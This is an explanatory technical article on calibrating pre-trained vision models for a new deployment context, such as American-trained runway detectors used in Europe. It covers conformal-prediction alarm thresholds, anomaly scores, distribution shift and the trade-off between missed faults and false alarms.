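# Calibrating a pre-trained model for a new context with a small number of trials

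## What calibration before deployment is

Calibration before deployment prepares a trained machine-learning model for use in a new setting without changing the model itself. Engineers run the system a small number of times in the new setting, record where the model was right and wrong, and use the records to set a number, such as an alarm threshold or an error margin. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, describe the practice as "running a few pre-deployment trials" in a context that the engineers already know differs from the training data. In one of their two examples, operators want to fly an autonomous aircraft in Europe, but its vision system learned from images of American runways. In the other, a robot's builders install an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Both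 examples are hypothetical, and all the paper's experiments ran in simulation.

The same research group had described a similar situation a year earlier. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) imagined a drone delivery service that moves to a new country, runs a few trials there, and uses the data to adapt its model. The 2023 paper also uses trials but doesn't adapt the model. Its statistical method comes from *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* by Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021). They showed that 30 recorded dangerous situations can be enough to tune a warning system that provably misses no more than 5% of such situations, in a particular sense of "provably" explained below. Conformal prediction is a family of methods, dating from the early 2000s, that uses the ranks of past errors to give guarantees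 about future ones.

In the formal setup, a context is a probability distribution over environments, and each run begins with an environment drawn at random from it. For the aircraft, Europe is some proportion of dry mornings, some proportion of wet nights, and so on. Regulators work with a related idea, the operational design domain, which is the written list of conditions in which a system may operate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European aviation regulator's definition covers environment, geography and time of day. Such a list can include rain without specifying how often it rains, but the statistics of calibration depend on that frequency.

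### The parts of a monitored system

In one example, an aircraft taxis along a runway without a human steering, while a camera on its exterior takes a stream of pictures. The model, a deep neural network, uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. The controller uses these estimates to steer. Its designers know that the estimates are never exact, so they design for errors up to a fixed bound. A larger error is a perception fault, and once one occurs, the designers' argument that the aircraft stays on the tarmac no longer holds.

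Nobody can measure the model's error during the run, because that would require knowing the true position, which the camera was there to supply. So a separate program computes an anomaly score, a number meant to rise when the model's output becomes unreliable. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it on the same pictures as the model. It rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images serves as the score. The runtime monitor is a rule that raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm starts the fallback, an action that keeps the system safe without the model's output. For the taxiing aircraft, that means braking to a stop.

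The score is the weak part of this chain. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guerin and others, call unfamiliar input a rough proxy for model error at best, since a model may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Sinha and colleagues respond by assuming nothing about the score's quality. If the score has little to do with the model's errors, their procedure still limits the share of missed faults, but it sets such a cautious threshold that false alarms are frequent.

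The fallback also depends on assumptions. Landing whenever the vision model fails is fine for a drone over a field but dangerous over a busy road. The paper uses model predictive control (the "MPC" in its title), which recomputes the planned path at every time step, to keep a safe fallback within reach before any alarm sounds. It also assumes that some instruments stay accurate when the vision model fails, so that the aircraft still has a correct reading of its own speed, for example. The trials set the alarm threshold. Ensuring that braking or landing is safe once the alarm has sounded is a separate engineering problem, and a well-tuned threshold is not evidence that it has been solved.

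### Three things called calibration

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide between them.

Calibration can mean setting an alarm threshold. In the driver-warning system that Luo and colleagues built, a prediction model forecasts how near the closest car will come, and calibration sets the forecast distance below which the alarm sounds. The aim is to keep the miss rate, the share of situations that turn dangerous without a warning, at or below a chosen level. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) has the same aim for a robot's control policy. People mark the errors, and an alert switches the robot to a backup safety mode.

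Calibration can also mean putting an error margin around an output. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) use a detector that draws a box around the runway in an aerial image. The next stage of the landing system crops the image to that box and looks for the runway's corners, and the position estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than three are visible. A box that cuts off part of the runway is therefore worse than one that is slightly too big. On images not used for training, the researchers measure how far the true runway extends beyond each side of the box, then move each side outward far enough to enclose the runway in a chosen share of cases.

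One meaning of calibration concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives some images a 20% chance of showing another aircraft on the runway. If its probabilities are calibrated, about one in five of those images will show one. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks' probabilities became less trustworthy even as the networks made fewer classification errors, and that temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction, was often the best remedy.

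None of the three makes the model more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling changes a network's confidence but not its classification accuracy. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a more extreme example, a function that is perfectly calibrated even though it outputs the same average probability for every input. If one approach in fifty has another aircraft on the runway, a program that always outputs 2% is calibrated, but its output is the same whether or not the runway is clear. Similarly, if the American vision system turns out to be bad at European runways, calibrating its threshold produces an aircraft that keeps braking, and calibrating its margin produces a box that covers half the airfield.

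Retraining, the alternative to calibration, aims to reduce the errors themselves by changing the model's parameters using data from the new setting. The 2022 paper by Sinha and colleagues notes that adapting a model this way often brings drastic improvements, even with simple algorithms. A team with thousands of labelled European images should probably use most of them for retraining, while calibration suits a team with dozens of runs. A team can do both if it keeps the two sets of data separate and calibrates last, because the retrained model makes different mistakes and a threshold computed for the old model is of little use for it.

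### Distribution shift

A move from America to Europe changes the data that the model meets, and the usual name for this is distribution shift. Write *x* for the input (an image) and *y* for the truth about it (runway or no runway, pedestrian or no pedestrian). The joint probability of the two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The standard kinds of shift correspond to a change in one factor while its partner stays the same.

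In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y | x), does not. The standard example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, adds the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom, where the weather, the other vehicles and the road layout all differ from what its designers expected.

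In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. The 2022 paper's example is a pedestrian detector used in a country where pedestrians look much the same but are more common. This shift makes the model's stated probabilities wrong. Suppose pedestrians appear in 5% of images at home and 20% abroad. By Bayes' rule, an image that should get a 30% probability of containing a pedestrian at home should get about 67% abroad. A detector calibrated at home would still give it 30%, less than half the correct probability.

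In concept shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same, so the same picture now has a different right answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen where classes depend on a frame of reference. For example, a red-ringed speed limit sign reading 50 means miles per hour in Britain and kilometres per hour in France. Similarly, a model that judges distance from painted runway markings would be wrong at any airport that paints the same marking at a different distance from the runway's end, even if the picture is clear.

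(Usage varies. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a wholly new class as label shift, while the Stanford group uses "concept shift" more loosely for any fundamental change in how the data arise.)

A real move combines all of these differences, and engineers don't know how much each one contributes. Calibration doesn't require them to know, because the trials take place in the new context and record the model's errors there, however large the gap from the training data and whatever its kind. Calibration can still fail if later operation differs from the trials. For example, trials on European runways in summer account for the move across the Atlantic but not for winter conditions.

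### Ranks, and why few trials can be enough

The guarantees rest on an assumption about how the trials relate to the runs that follow. The familiar assumption is that they are all independent draws from one distribution, which means that every run comes from the same context and no run's outcome affects another's. Conformal prediction needs only a weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the data is the same in every order. If you pick ten airports at random from a list of forty, without repeats, the picks are not independent, because each one removes an airport from the list. They are still exchangeable, because every order of the ten is equally likely.

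Suppose engineers make nine trial runs at nine of those airports and note the largest centreline error in each. In metres, and sorted, they get 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. The aircraft then makes a tenth run, at the tenth airport. What is the chance that its error exceeds 1.4 metres? If the ten runs are exchangeable, nothing marks out the tenth, and its error is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. It comes out largest with probability one in ten. A margin of 1.4 metres therefore covers the new run with probability 90%, with no bell curve and no theory of how the network goes wrong. (The 90% is an average over all the sets of nine trials that might have come up. An unusually easy set of nine gives a margin that is too small, and nothing in the numbers would reveal it.)

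If the first nine runs take place in June and the tenth in November fog, the tenth differs from the others. Its chance of having the largest error is then more than one in ten, so the calculation fails.

Exchangeability also affects what counts as a trial. Consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one run can't be treated as a thousand trials. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues take a single moment from each run. The assumption is easier to meet in deployment. Luo and colleagues point out that several snippets from one drive depend on each other, but each snippet taken singly can still be exchangeable with the calibration data. The guarantee then holds for each snippet, though the failures may occur together. Clustered failures matter little to a driver who will rarely face more than one dangerous moment, but they should matter to a company with a large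 fleet, which could see many missed warnings at once.

The nine-run calculation did not depend on the size of the network. With a million parameters or a billion, the tenth run would still have had one chance in ten of ranking last. Calibration only picks one number from a sorted list, whereas retraining has to fit a great many parameters. This is the central idea of the approach, and in the 2023 paper's words the strength of the guarantee grows with the calibration data "irrespective of DNN complexity" (a DNN is a deep neural network). The paper's taxiing simulation used 100 calibration runs, compared with 40,000 training images, although the two figures are not quite comparable because a run contains many images.

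The number of trials depends on how small a miss rate the engineers want and on how often the model fails. Luo and colleagues' method needs about 1/ε examples of failure for a miss rate of ε, which is 20 for 5%. If the model fails in one run out of ten, collecting 20 failures takes around 200 runs.

All of this depends on the trials resembling deployment. In the bound that Sinha and colleagues prove, any mismatch adds to the miss rate the total variation distance between faults in the trials and faults in later operation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two distributions. A distance of 0.1 raises a 5% limit to 15%, and running more trials with the same mismatch does not reduce it. They say that this term cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions. They remove it by assuming that the mix of environments stays fixed after the trials,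 and that the fallback-ready controller also steers during the trials, with the true error triggering the fallback.

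## Deciding whether a few trials can answer the question

Any mismatch between the trials and later operation adds directly to the miss rate, so a team should look for mismatches before it books any flights. The easiest way is to list everything that differs between the old context and the new one, and note how the team would find out about each difference. Some differences are already documented in regulations, airport charts and climate records. Others affect so many runs that even a small set of trials will reveal them. Some conditions are so rare or seasonal that the trials will probably miss them. These need the most thought, because a threshold computed from the trials won't account for them.

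### An inventory for runways

For the vision system that learned from American runways and is about to fly in Europe, the obvious first thing to compare is the runway markings. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for airport markings and lights, and the United States publishes a list of its departures from them. According to the FAA's *AD 1.1*, a chapter of the American regulator's official handbook for pilots, federal aerodromes follow the ICAO standards apart from the listed exceptions, while other owners are only encouraged to. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own design specification, which it reissued in 2025.

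Most of the American entries below come from the FAA's *Section 3. Airport Marking Aids and Signs*, which lists the markings for each type of runway, and from CFI Notebook's *Airport Markings & Signs*, a flight-training page that gives dimensions. A precision runway has instrument guidance in both direction and height.

| Marking | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Runway number below 10 | Single digit, as in 9 | Leading zero, as in 09 |
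| Centre line | 36.6 m stripes with 24.4 m gaps | Stripe plus gap of 50 to 75 m, with stripes of at least 30 m |
| Start of the aiming point marking | About 305 m past the threshold | At least 150, 250, 300 or 400 m, depending on the landing distance |
| Touchdown zone | Groups of three, two and one bars, 150 m apart | Same spacing, with either single broad bars or groups of bars |
| Side stripes | Precision runways | Precision runways, and others whose edges are hard to see |

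Some of these differences may not matter. The American centre line repeats every 61 metres, which is within the European range, so a European centre line can look exactly like an American one. The aiming point, a pair of broad white stripes at which a landing pilot aims, is more worrying. On a European runway with 2,400 metres or more available for landing, it begins at least 400 metres past the threshold, some 95 metres further than in the United States. A model that judges distance from painted markings, like the one in the previous section, could misplace the threshold by that much, which on a three-degree approach means a height error of about five metres. A fixed correction would not solve the problem, because at airports with a PAPI (a row of lights that shows pilots whether they are too high or too low) the stripes start where the lights' approach slope meets the runway, which varies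 between runways. A pilot in the forum thread *Runway Aiming Point Markings* quotes nearly the same rule from ICAO, so the same problem could occur well beyond Europe.

Nobody knows in advance whether a particular network relies on that cue. The team can look up the difference in paint, but it needs trials to measure its effect on the network.

The FAA's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* lists other differences that are easy to overlook. American airports mark a closed runway with a yellow cross, whereas the international standard is white. The United States also has no standard for taking a light out of service when it is misaligned or has fallen below half its specified brightness. The American training pictures may therefore contain dimmer lights than the model will meet in Europe, which could help the model. An inventory of differences should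 carry a date because the list changes. The FAA's *Aeronautical Information Publication* (2026) records a replacement page dated 9 July 2026.

Airports may not look the way regulations require. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of about 110,000 computer-generated landing images and found that an open database of runway corners was typically off by a few metres, and sometimes by more where maintenance crews had repainted the markings.

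The camera also belongs in the inventory, because it limits the detail in each image. An example configuration from the same dataset has images 1,024 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view. The dataset covers the approach from 6,000 metres to 280 metres. At 6,000 metres, a 45-metre-wide runway spans about seven pixels and a 1.8-metre threshold stripe spans a quarter of a pixel. Differences in fine markings can hardly affect the model at that distance, because the camera can't resolve them. At 280 metres, the same stripe is almost six pixels wide. If the European aircraft's camera had a 90-degree field of view and the same number of pixels, the distant runway would shrink from seven pixels to four.

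Terrain and weather are harder to list completely. Maps show which airports have a hillside where the training pictures had open sky. Climate records show how often each airport has fog or snow, and latitude determines how high the sun gets in winter. Trials will show whether a wet runway or a village beside the airfield causes the model to make errors, because both are common, but they will probably not include a closed runway marked with a white cross or the first snowfall after the markings have worn thin.

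A condition that occurs in 2% of runs has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of being absent from all of 50 independent trials. Even if it does occur, it will usually do so only once or twice, which is too few times to judge how well the model handles it. For each rare condition, the team therefore needs to decide whether to stage a separate test, exclude the condition from operation, or accept the risk in writing.

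A computer can compile part of an inventory from the images. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, compared satellite pictures from Southern and Northern California, each labelled as showing an aircraft or not. They described every picture by 12 simple properties, such as average brightness and variation in colour, and sorted each property into three levels. This gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible combinations of property, level and label. The southern pictures contained 60 of them and the northern pictures 67. Eight of the northern combinations never occurred in the south, and all eight involved aircraft, half of them in dark pictures. A team can use such a list to decide which combinations to investigate, but it doesn't explain why the north is different, and it leaves out anything that the chosen properties don't measure.

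### How far performance has fallen

The Californian study also tested how a model performed after the move. The researchers trained a network on about 22,000 southern images and ran it on about 10,000 northern ones. They report that its performance dropped significantly and that it was right 93% of the time in the north. The operator in their scenario required 98%, so the five-point gap is the shortfall against that requirement, not the accuracy lost in the move. Still, the network made about 700 errors, even though the state and the task were the same.

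Much of the evidence on runways comes from a series of datasets that began with *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), which contains synthetic images of landing approaches and some labelled footage of real ones. Its 2026 successor, by Bougacha and colleagues, covers 260 of the world's busiest airports. They put about half of the airports in the training set and kept the rest for testing, so no model could score well by remembering a particular place. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many runways a detector finds with how many false detections it makes. At the unseen airports, a detector scored 0.967 when a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. The score fell to 0.812 when the required overlap rose to three quarters, so the detector was much more reliable at finding a new runway than at outlining it. Bougacha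 and colleagues give no matching score for the training airports, so it is unclear how much of this weakness comes from the change of airport.

By the loose measure, detectors seem to score only slightly lower on a mixture of real and synthetic images than on synthetic images alone. Zouzou and colleagues used the original dataset, and their two detectors scored 99.5% and 99.0% on synthetic validation images. On a test set that included real footage, they scored 96.9% and 98.1%, apparently by the same criterion.

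A detector's performance can drop even when the places stay the same. Bougacha and colleagues generated pictures of the same approaches to the same airports with five tools, three based on satellite imagery and two flight simulators. They trained detectors on pictures from one tool and tested them on pictures from the others. The detector trained only on X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on all the rest. Detectors trained on two of the satellite-based tools worked reasonably well on each other's pictures, and training on all five sources together gave the best overall results. Because the airports and camera positions were the same throughout, the drop must come mainly from the way each tool draws a scene. A threshold set from trials in a simulator may therefore describe the model's behaviour only in that simulator.

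In 2019, Benjamin Recht and three co-authors tested ImageNet classifiers like the one in the robot example on new images, which they collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers, all from the 2010s, lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, even though nobody had deliberately changed the task or the setting. A team that assumes its new context is "basically the same" should keep this result in mind, though the size of the loss depends on the model and doesn't carry over to today's classifiers.

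Given these figures, it isn't safe to assume that an American runway model would do only slightly worse in Europe, though they don't predict how it would do there. They also suggest that the measure of success matters as much as how far the model is moved.

### Calibrate, fine-tune, restrict or refuse

Calibrating the model as it stands makes most sense when its errors in the new context are moderate and a margin or an alarm can handle them. For example, the two runway detectors tested by Zouzou and colleagues had excellent overlap scores, but they got only 0.8% and 1.3% on a stricter score that also requires the box to contain the entire runway, because nearly every box cut part of it off. One form of calibration moved the sides of the first detector's boxes outward by about nine pixels on average, which raised its strict score to 57%. The researchers had asked for boxes that enclose the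 runway in only 70% of cases, which limited how high the score could go. This option needs only dozens of runs, and earlier tests of the model remain relevant.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples from the new context, often adjusting only part of the network. In the Californian study, Cody and colleagues retrained one layer on 80% of the northern images, roughly 8,000, and accuracy rose to 98%. They also tried adding only 157 northern images to the southern training set and training on both together. Accuracy was 97% when they chose images containing combinations missing from the south, and 95% when they chose images at random.

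The advantage of careful selection may be smaller than it looks in that comparison. The researchers had to remove the chosen images from the northern test set, and these were the unusual images and probably the hardest ones. If the original model had got all 157 wrong, removing them would have raised its score by about 1.5 points without any learning. Even the random additions helped, though, and most projects could label 157 pictures.

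The price of such gains is a model whose earlier test results no longer apply. It may even have become worse at American runways.

Fine-tuning also creates a temptation to use the same data twice. Return to the nine taxiing runs from the previous section, whose largest centreline error was 1.4 metres. Suppose the team first fine-tunes the model on those nine runs, until its error on every one of them is below 0.2 metres, and then uses the nine new errors to set a margin. The margin comes out at less than 0.2 metres. But the tenth airport was not part of the training, and the error there might still be 0.8. The argument about ranks required that nothing mark out the tenth run from the others. Now something does, because the model has practised on nine of them. This is why conformal prediction, in its standard form, needs a calibration set that the model has never learned from. (Some variants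 reuse data by refitting the model many times, so that each case gets its score from a version trained without it.)

Splitting the pictures at random is not enough either, because two pictures of the same runway taken a second apart could end up on opposite sides of the split. The model would then be fine-tuned on a near copy of a calibration case. It is safer to divide the data by airport, as Bougacha and colleagues did for training and testing. A team with 60 runs at 20 airports might fine-tune on the runs from 10 airports and calibrate on those from the other 10.

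Instead of improving the model, the team can narrow its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it has to work. *LARD 2.0* limits this domain to the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold, at most three degrees to either side, with a descent angle between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, in good weather and with the threshold stripes present. A team can go through its inventory and turn awkward items into similar limits: daylight only, no snow, and only runways whose aiming point is where the model assumes it to be.

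Such limits work only if the operator can check them without the model's help. The operator can check whether an airport is on an approved list or whether the visibility in the weather report meets a minimum, but can't check a condition like "no confusing shadows" this way.

It also makes sense to train on a wider range than the one in which the system may operate, so that the detector doesn't suddenly miss the runway when an aircraft drifts slightly past its permitted angle. Bougacha and colleagues tested detectors on 8,178 runway views that lay just outside their limits, by up to twice the permitted range. A detector trained only on runways inside the limits detected about 56% of these, while one trained on both groups detected 95%. The comparison slightly favours the second detector, because the first had learned to treat runways outside the limits as background.

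Restricting where a model is used can mislead a team that chooses the restriction after seeing the trials. Suppose the model fails at three of 20 airports and the team drops those three. The remaining 17 have a perfect record only because the team removed the failures. If the failures had chance causes, such as a passing cloud, the model will fail just as often at the remaining airports. The team needs new trials of the restricted system before computing a threshold for it.

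The last option is not to deploy, and a few trials can be enough to justify it. Suppose the designers can tolerate a fault in 1% of runs, and the model has faults in three of its first ten. If the true rate were 1%, three or more faults would occur in only about one of every 9,000 sets of ten runs, so the team can stop testing and decline to deploy. Ten runs without a fault would be much weaker evidence that the model meets the 1% limit, because a model that fails in 10% of runs still has a 35% chance of producing that result. Not deploying is also right when the inventory contains a dangerous condition that the team can neither test nor exclude.

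### When the anomaly score doesn't separate good from bad

A poor anomaly score causes frequent false alarms. If the score is unrelated to the model's errors, faults and good outputs have the same distribution of scores. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of faults therefore also flags 95% of good outputs, and the aircraft brakes almost every time it sets off.

Real scores fall somewhere between useless and perfect. As an illustration, assume that scores for good and faulty outputs both follow bell curves of the same width. If the two averages are one standard deviation apart, catching 95% of faults means a false alarm in 74% of good runs. At two standard deviations it is 36%, and at three it is 9%. Running more trials would locate the threshold more precisely, but those percentages would stay the same because they depend on the score. (How to choose between misses and false alarms is a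 matter for the next section.)

The operator cares about the total share of runs that alarms interrupt. If the model has a fault in one run out of ten, and the score separates faulty runs from normal ones by two standard deviations, alarms will interrupt about 42% of runs (9.5% with real faults and 32.4% without). Even with a perfect score, alarms would interrupt one run in ten, so frequent faults can make calibration pointless however good the monitor is.

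A score can also help detect one kind of error but not another. Cody and colleagues measured how far northern images were from the southern ones, on a scale where more negative numbers mean further away. Images with an aircraft averaged −8.70 when the model recognised it and −11.08 when the model missed it. Images without an aircraft averaged almost the same whether the model was right (−9.97) or wrong (−10.10). A monitor based on this distance might therefore catch some missed aircraft but would help little with false sightings.

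A score that worked well in the original context can work poorly in a new one. The model's own stated confidence is a common choice of score, but Sinha and colleagues note that classification networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar data. The autoencoder from the previous section learned to rebuild American scenes, so it may give every European picture a high score. If the scores of good and faulty outputs all rise by the same amount, calibration can correct for this by raising the threshold. But if all European pictures get equally high scores, no threshold will separate the good outputs from the faulty ones.

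Engineers can do a rough check in a few minutes, but only if the trials include some faults. They find the lowest score among the faulty runs and count how many good runs score higher. If 40 out of 45 do, a threshold that catches all the observed faults will also stop most of the good runs, and the engineers should look for a better score before running more trials.

Retraining the autoencoder on European pictures while leaving the American runway model unchanged could make the scores misleading. The autoencoder would learn to rebuild European scenes well, so the scores would fall even for scenes that the runway model still misreads, where they need to be high.

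## Setting an alarm threshold from trial data

If faulty outputs tend to score higher than good ones, engineers must still choose the score that triggers the alarm. They often plot misses against false alarms for every possible threshold and choose a point that looks acceptable. Luo and colleagues object that this gives no guarantee, because a threshold may catch all 30 recorded faults partly by luck. A monitor that misses 5% of faults on average has a 21% chance (0.95^30) of catching 30 in a row. Their algorithm also sets the threshold from recorded faults, but it uses only the ranks of the scores, which lets them prove a limit on the miss rate.

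### From recorded faults to a threshold

The engineers first define an unsafe outcome as a measured quantity, such as the taxiing aircraft's position error, crossing a limit. The guarantee applies only to outcomes that meet this definition. Suppose the controller can tolerate an error of 1.5 metres, but the engineers count every error above one metre to collect more cases. The guarantee then covers all errors above one metre as a group, so the monitor could miss most of those above 1.5 metres and still meet the guarantee.

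Next, the engineers run the trials and keep the anomaly scores of the *M* unsafe ones. The safe trials don't affect the threshold, so faults can be more common in the trials than in later operation. A team can look for difficult conditions to collect faults faster, as long as these faults resemble those in later operation. Luo and colleagues simulated this by deleting safe examples from their calibration data, and the results hardly changed.

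In operation, the monitor computes the new score and counts how many of the *M* recorded fault scores are higher. Call this count *N*. The monitor raises an alarm if

(N + 1) / (M + 1) ≤ 1 − ε

where ε is a small level that the engineers choose. In other words, it raises an alarm unless the new output looks safer than nearly all the recorded faults. (In the original paper a higher score means safer, so the inequalities between scores run the other way. If scores tie, a random draw settles their order.)

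The miss rate of this rule is at most ε + 1/(M + 1). To see why, suppose that the new run does turn out to be a fault. Its score joins the *M* recorded fault scores, which makes *M* + 1 in all. If the runs are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among them, so *N* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *M*. (Keeping only the faults doesn't upset this, because the same definition picks out the old faults and the new one.)

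The monitor misses the fault when N + 1 is greater than (1 − ε)(M + 1). Of the M + 1 possible values of N, the number that satisfy this is ε(M + 1) rounded up, which is less than ε(M + 1) + 1. Each value has probability 1/(M + 1), so the miss rate is less than ε + 1/(M + 1).

For example, suppose the trials produced 24 faults and the team wants to miss at most 10% of faults. The rounding term is 1/25 = 0.04, which leaves ε = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when (*N* + 1)/25 ≤ 0.94, that is, when *N* ≤ 22. This happens when the new score exceeds the second-lowest fault score.

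Suppose the three lowest fault scores were 0.31, 0.38 and 0.44. A new score of 0.40 has 22 fault scores above it, so the alarm sounds. A new score of 0.35 has 23 above it, so the aircraft carries on. The monitor misses a new fault only if its score is the lowest or second-lowest of the 25, including itself, which has a probability of 2/25, or 8%. The probability is below the 10% target because it rises by four percentage points with each rank, and the next step would be 12%.

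The 8% is an average over possible sets of trials, like the 90% in the example of nine taxiing runs. About 29% of the possible sets of 24 faults would give a threshold whose true miss rate is above 10%. (Ruling this out with a stated confidence takes more trials, which a later section counts.)

The 8% figure is also an average over kinds of fault. If most of the low-scoring faults occur in rain, the monitor could miss far more than 8% of faults on wet days and almost none on dry ones. Luo and colleagues leave separate guarantees for rain and dry weather to future work.

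The 8% is a share of faults, not of runs. If the model has a fault in one run out of ten, the aircraft will have a fault without an alarm in about one run out of 125.

### The price in false alarms

The proof never uses the quality of the score, which is why a poor score costs only false alarms.

Having too few recorded faults can cause false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a monitor uses only ranks and guarantees a miss rate of at most *r* based on *M* recorded faults, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (*M* + 1)*r*. With nine faults and a 5% limit on misses, the false alarm rate is at least 50%.

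With nine recorded faults, a monitor that withholds the alarm only for scores below all nine will miss one new fault in ten. To halve that rate, it has to sound the alarm at random half the time when it would have withheld it. Because this choice is random for faulty and good runs alike, at least half of the good runs also end in an alarm, which is the 50% bound. The bound falls to zero at 19 faults. Luo and colleagues suspect that the same bound applies to monitors that don't rely on ranks, but they haven't proved it.

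The other cause is overlap between the scores of good and faulty outputs. The table extends the previous section's bell-curve example, in which the two groups' average scores are two standard deviations apart, to 1,000 runs, 100 of them faulty.

| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Missed faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 20 | 111 |
| 10% | 24% | 10 | 213 |
| 5% | 36% | 5 | 325 |
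| 1% | 63% | 1 | 565 |

Cutting the miss rate from 20% to 10% brings about ten extra false alarms for each extra fault caught. Going from 10% to 5% adds about 22 per extra fault, and going from 5% to 1% adds about 60. A team can choose its target by deciding how many needless stops it would accept to prevent one missed fault. The choice also depends on how common faults are. If only ten runs in 1,000 are faulty, going from 10% to 5% adds about 250 false alarms for each extra fault caught.

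Luo and colleagues prioritize avoiding misses because an unnecessary warning might be only an inconvenience. This is reasonable for a dashboard light but less convincing when the alarm makes an aircraft brake to a stop on a runway where another is about to land, so the team should also count the danger of the fallback.

### Tests on driving and grasping

Luo and colleagues tested their driver-warning system on recorded drives. They used an existing forecasting model, Trajectron++, to predict distances, then adjusted them so that anything along the car's direction of travel counted as closer.

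The data came from two public collections, nuScenes, which has 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and one from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. To keep the cases exchangeable, the researchers drew one trajectory at random from each scene. This left roughly 50 to 70 unsafe situations for calibration. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with a new random split of the data each time, and averaged the results.

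The average miss rate stayed within the proven limit throughout and came within one or two percentage points of the chosen level. On nuScenes, false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe situations.

The paper also reports how much the miss rate varied between the 100 divisions of the Lyft data. At a level of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, which the researchers call very low. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a miss rate near 10% in a single test would not be unusual. Each test set probably had about 50 unsafe situations, and chance alone would produce roughly that much variation, so the result supports their claim that missed warnings did not cluster. It doesn't mean every test came out close to 6%.

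The random division also limits what the experiment can show about moving a system to a new place. Shuffling makes the calibration and test data exchangeable, which a team can't assume after a move. A harder test would have been to calibrate the system in Boston and try it in Singapore.

The second experiment used a dataset of computer-generated objects and a robot gripper. A neural network estimated the probability that a proposed grasp would succeed, and the researchers used this estimate as the score. At the 5% level, the monitor missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. At the 10% level, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%.

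They then mixed random numbers into the score. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but false alarms increased with the amount of noise. When the score was pure noise, the monitor flagged between 90% and 95% of good grasps.

### Calibrating on successful runs

Many builders of robot monitors instead set the threshold from successful runs, which *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes as standard practice in earlier work. This is attractive because a good robot produces plenty of successes, while failures are rare, can break things and come in forms that nobody listed beforehand.

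To set an alarm threshold, engineers take one number from each successful run, often its highest anomaly score, and sort these numbers. Using the highest score accounts for the many chances a long run has to trigger an alarm. They then set the threshold high enough that a new successful run has at most, say, a 10% chance of exceeding it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states its guarantee this way, as a limit on the probability of wrongly flagging a successful run.

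Such a threshold limits false alarms but not misses. If the score is unrelated to failure, a threshold that flags 5% of successful runs also flags 5% of failed ones, so it misses 95% of failures. Calibrating the same score on failed runs would give a 5% miss rate and false alarms in 95% of successful runs. A report that a monitor was "conformally calibrated at 5%" could describe either case, so a reader needs to know whether the engineers used successful or failed runs.

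In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) proves a limit on false alarms using only successful runs for calibration, and notes that a guarantee on detecting failures would also require unsuccessful runs. In one experiment, a real robot pushed a chair into place, and only ten successful runs were available for calibration. The monitor caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile, but ten runs can't support a 5% limit on false alarms. Even if the threshold were set at the highest of the ten scores, a new successful run would have a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of exceeding it.

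Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used even fewer trials. A technician remotely operated a two-armed robot that plugged cables into data-centre equipment, and the usual failure was a dropped cable. The researchers set thresholds from seven successful runs, aiming to pass 85% of good runs, and tested them on seven other successes and nine failures. The table gives results for five of the scores they compared, averaged over 32 random splits of the successful runs.

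| Score | Good runs passed | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| World-model prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Smoothness of movement | 64.7% | 25.3% |
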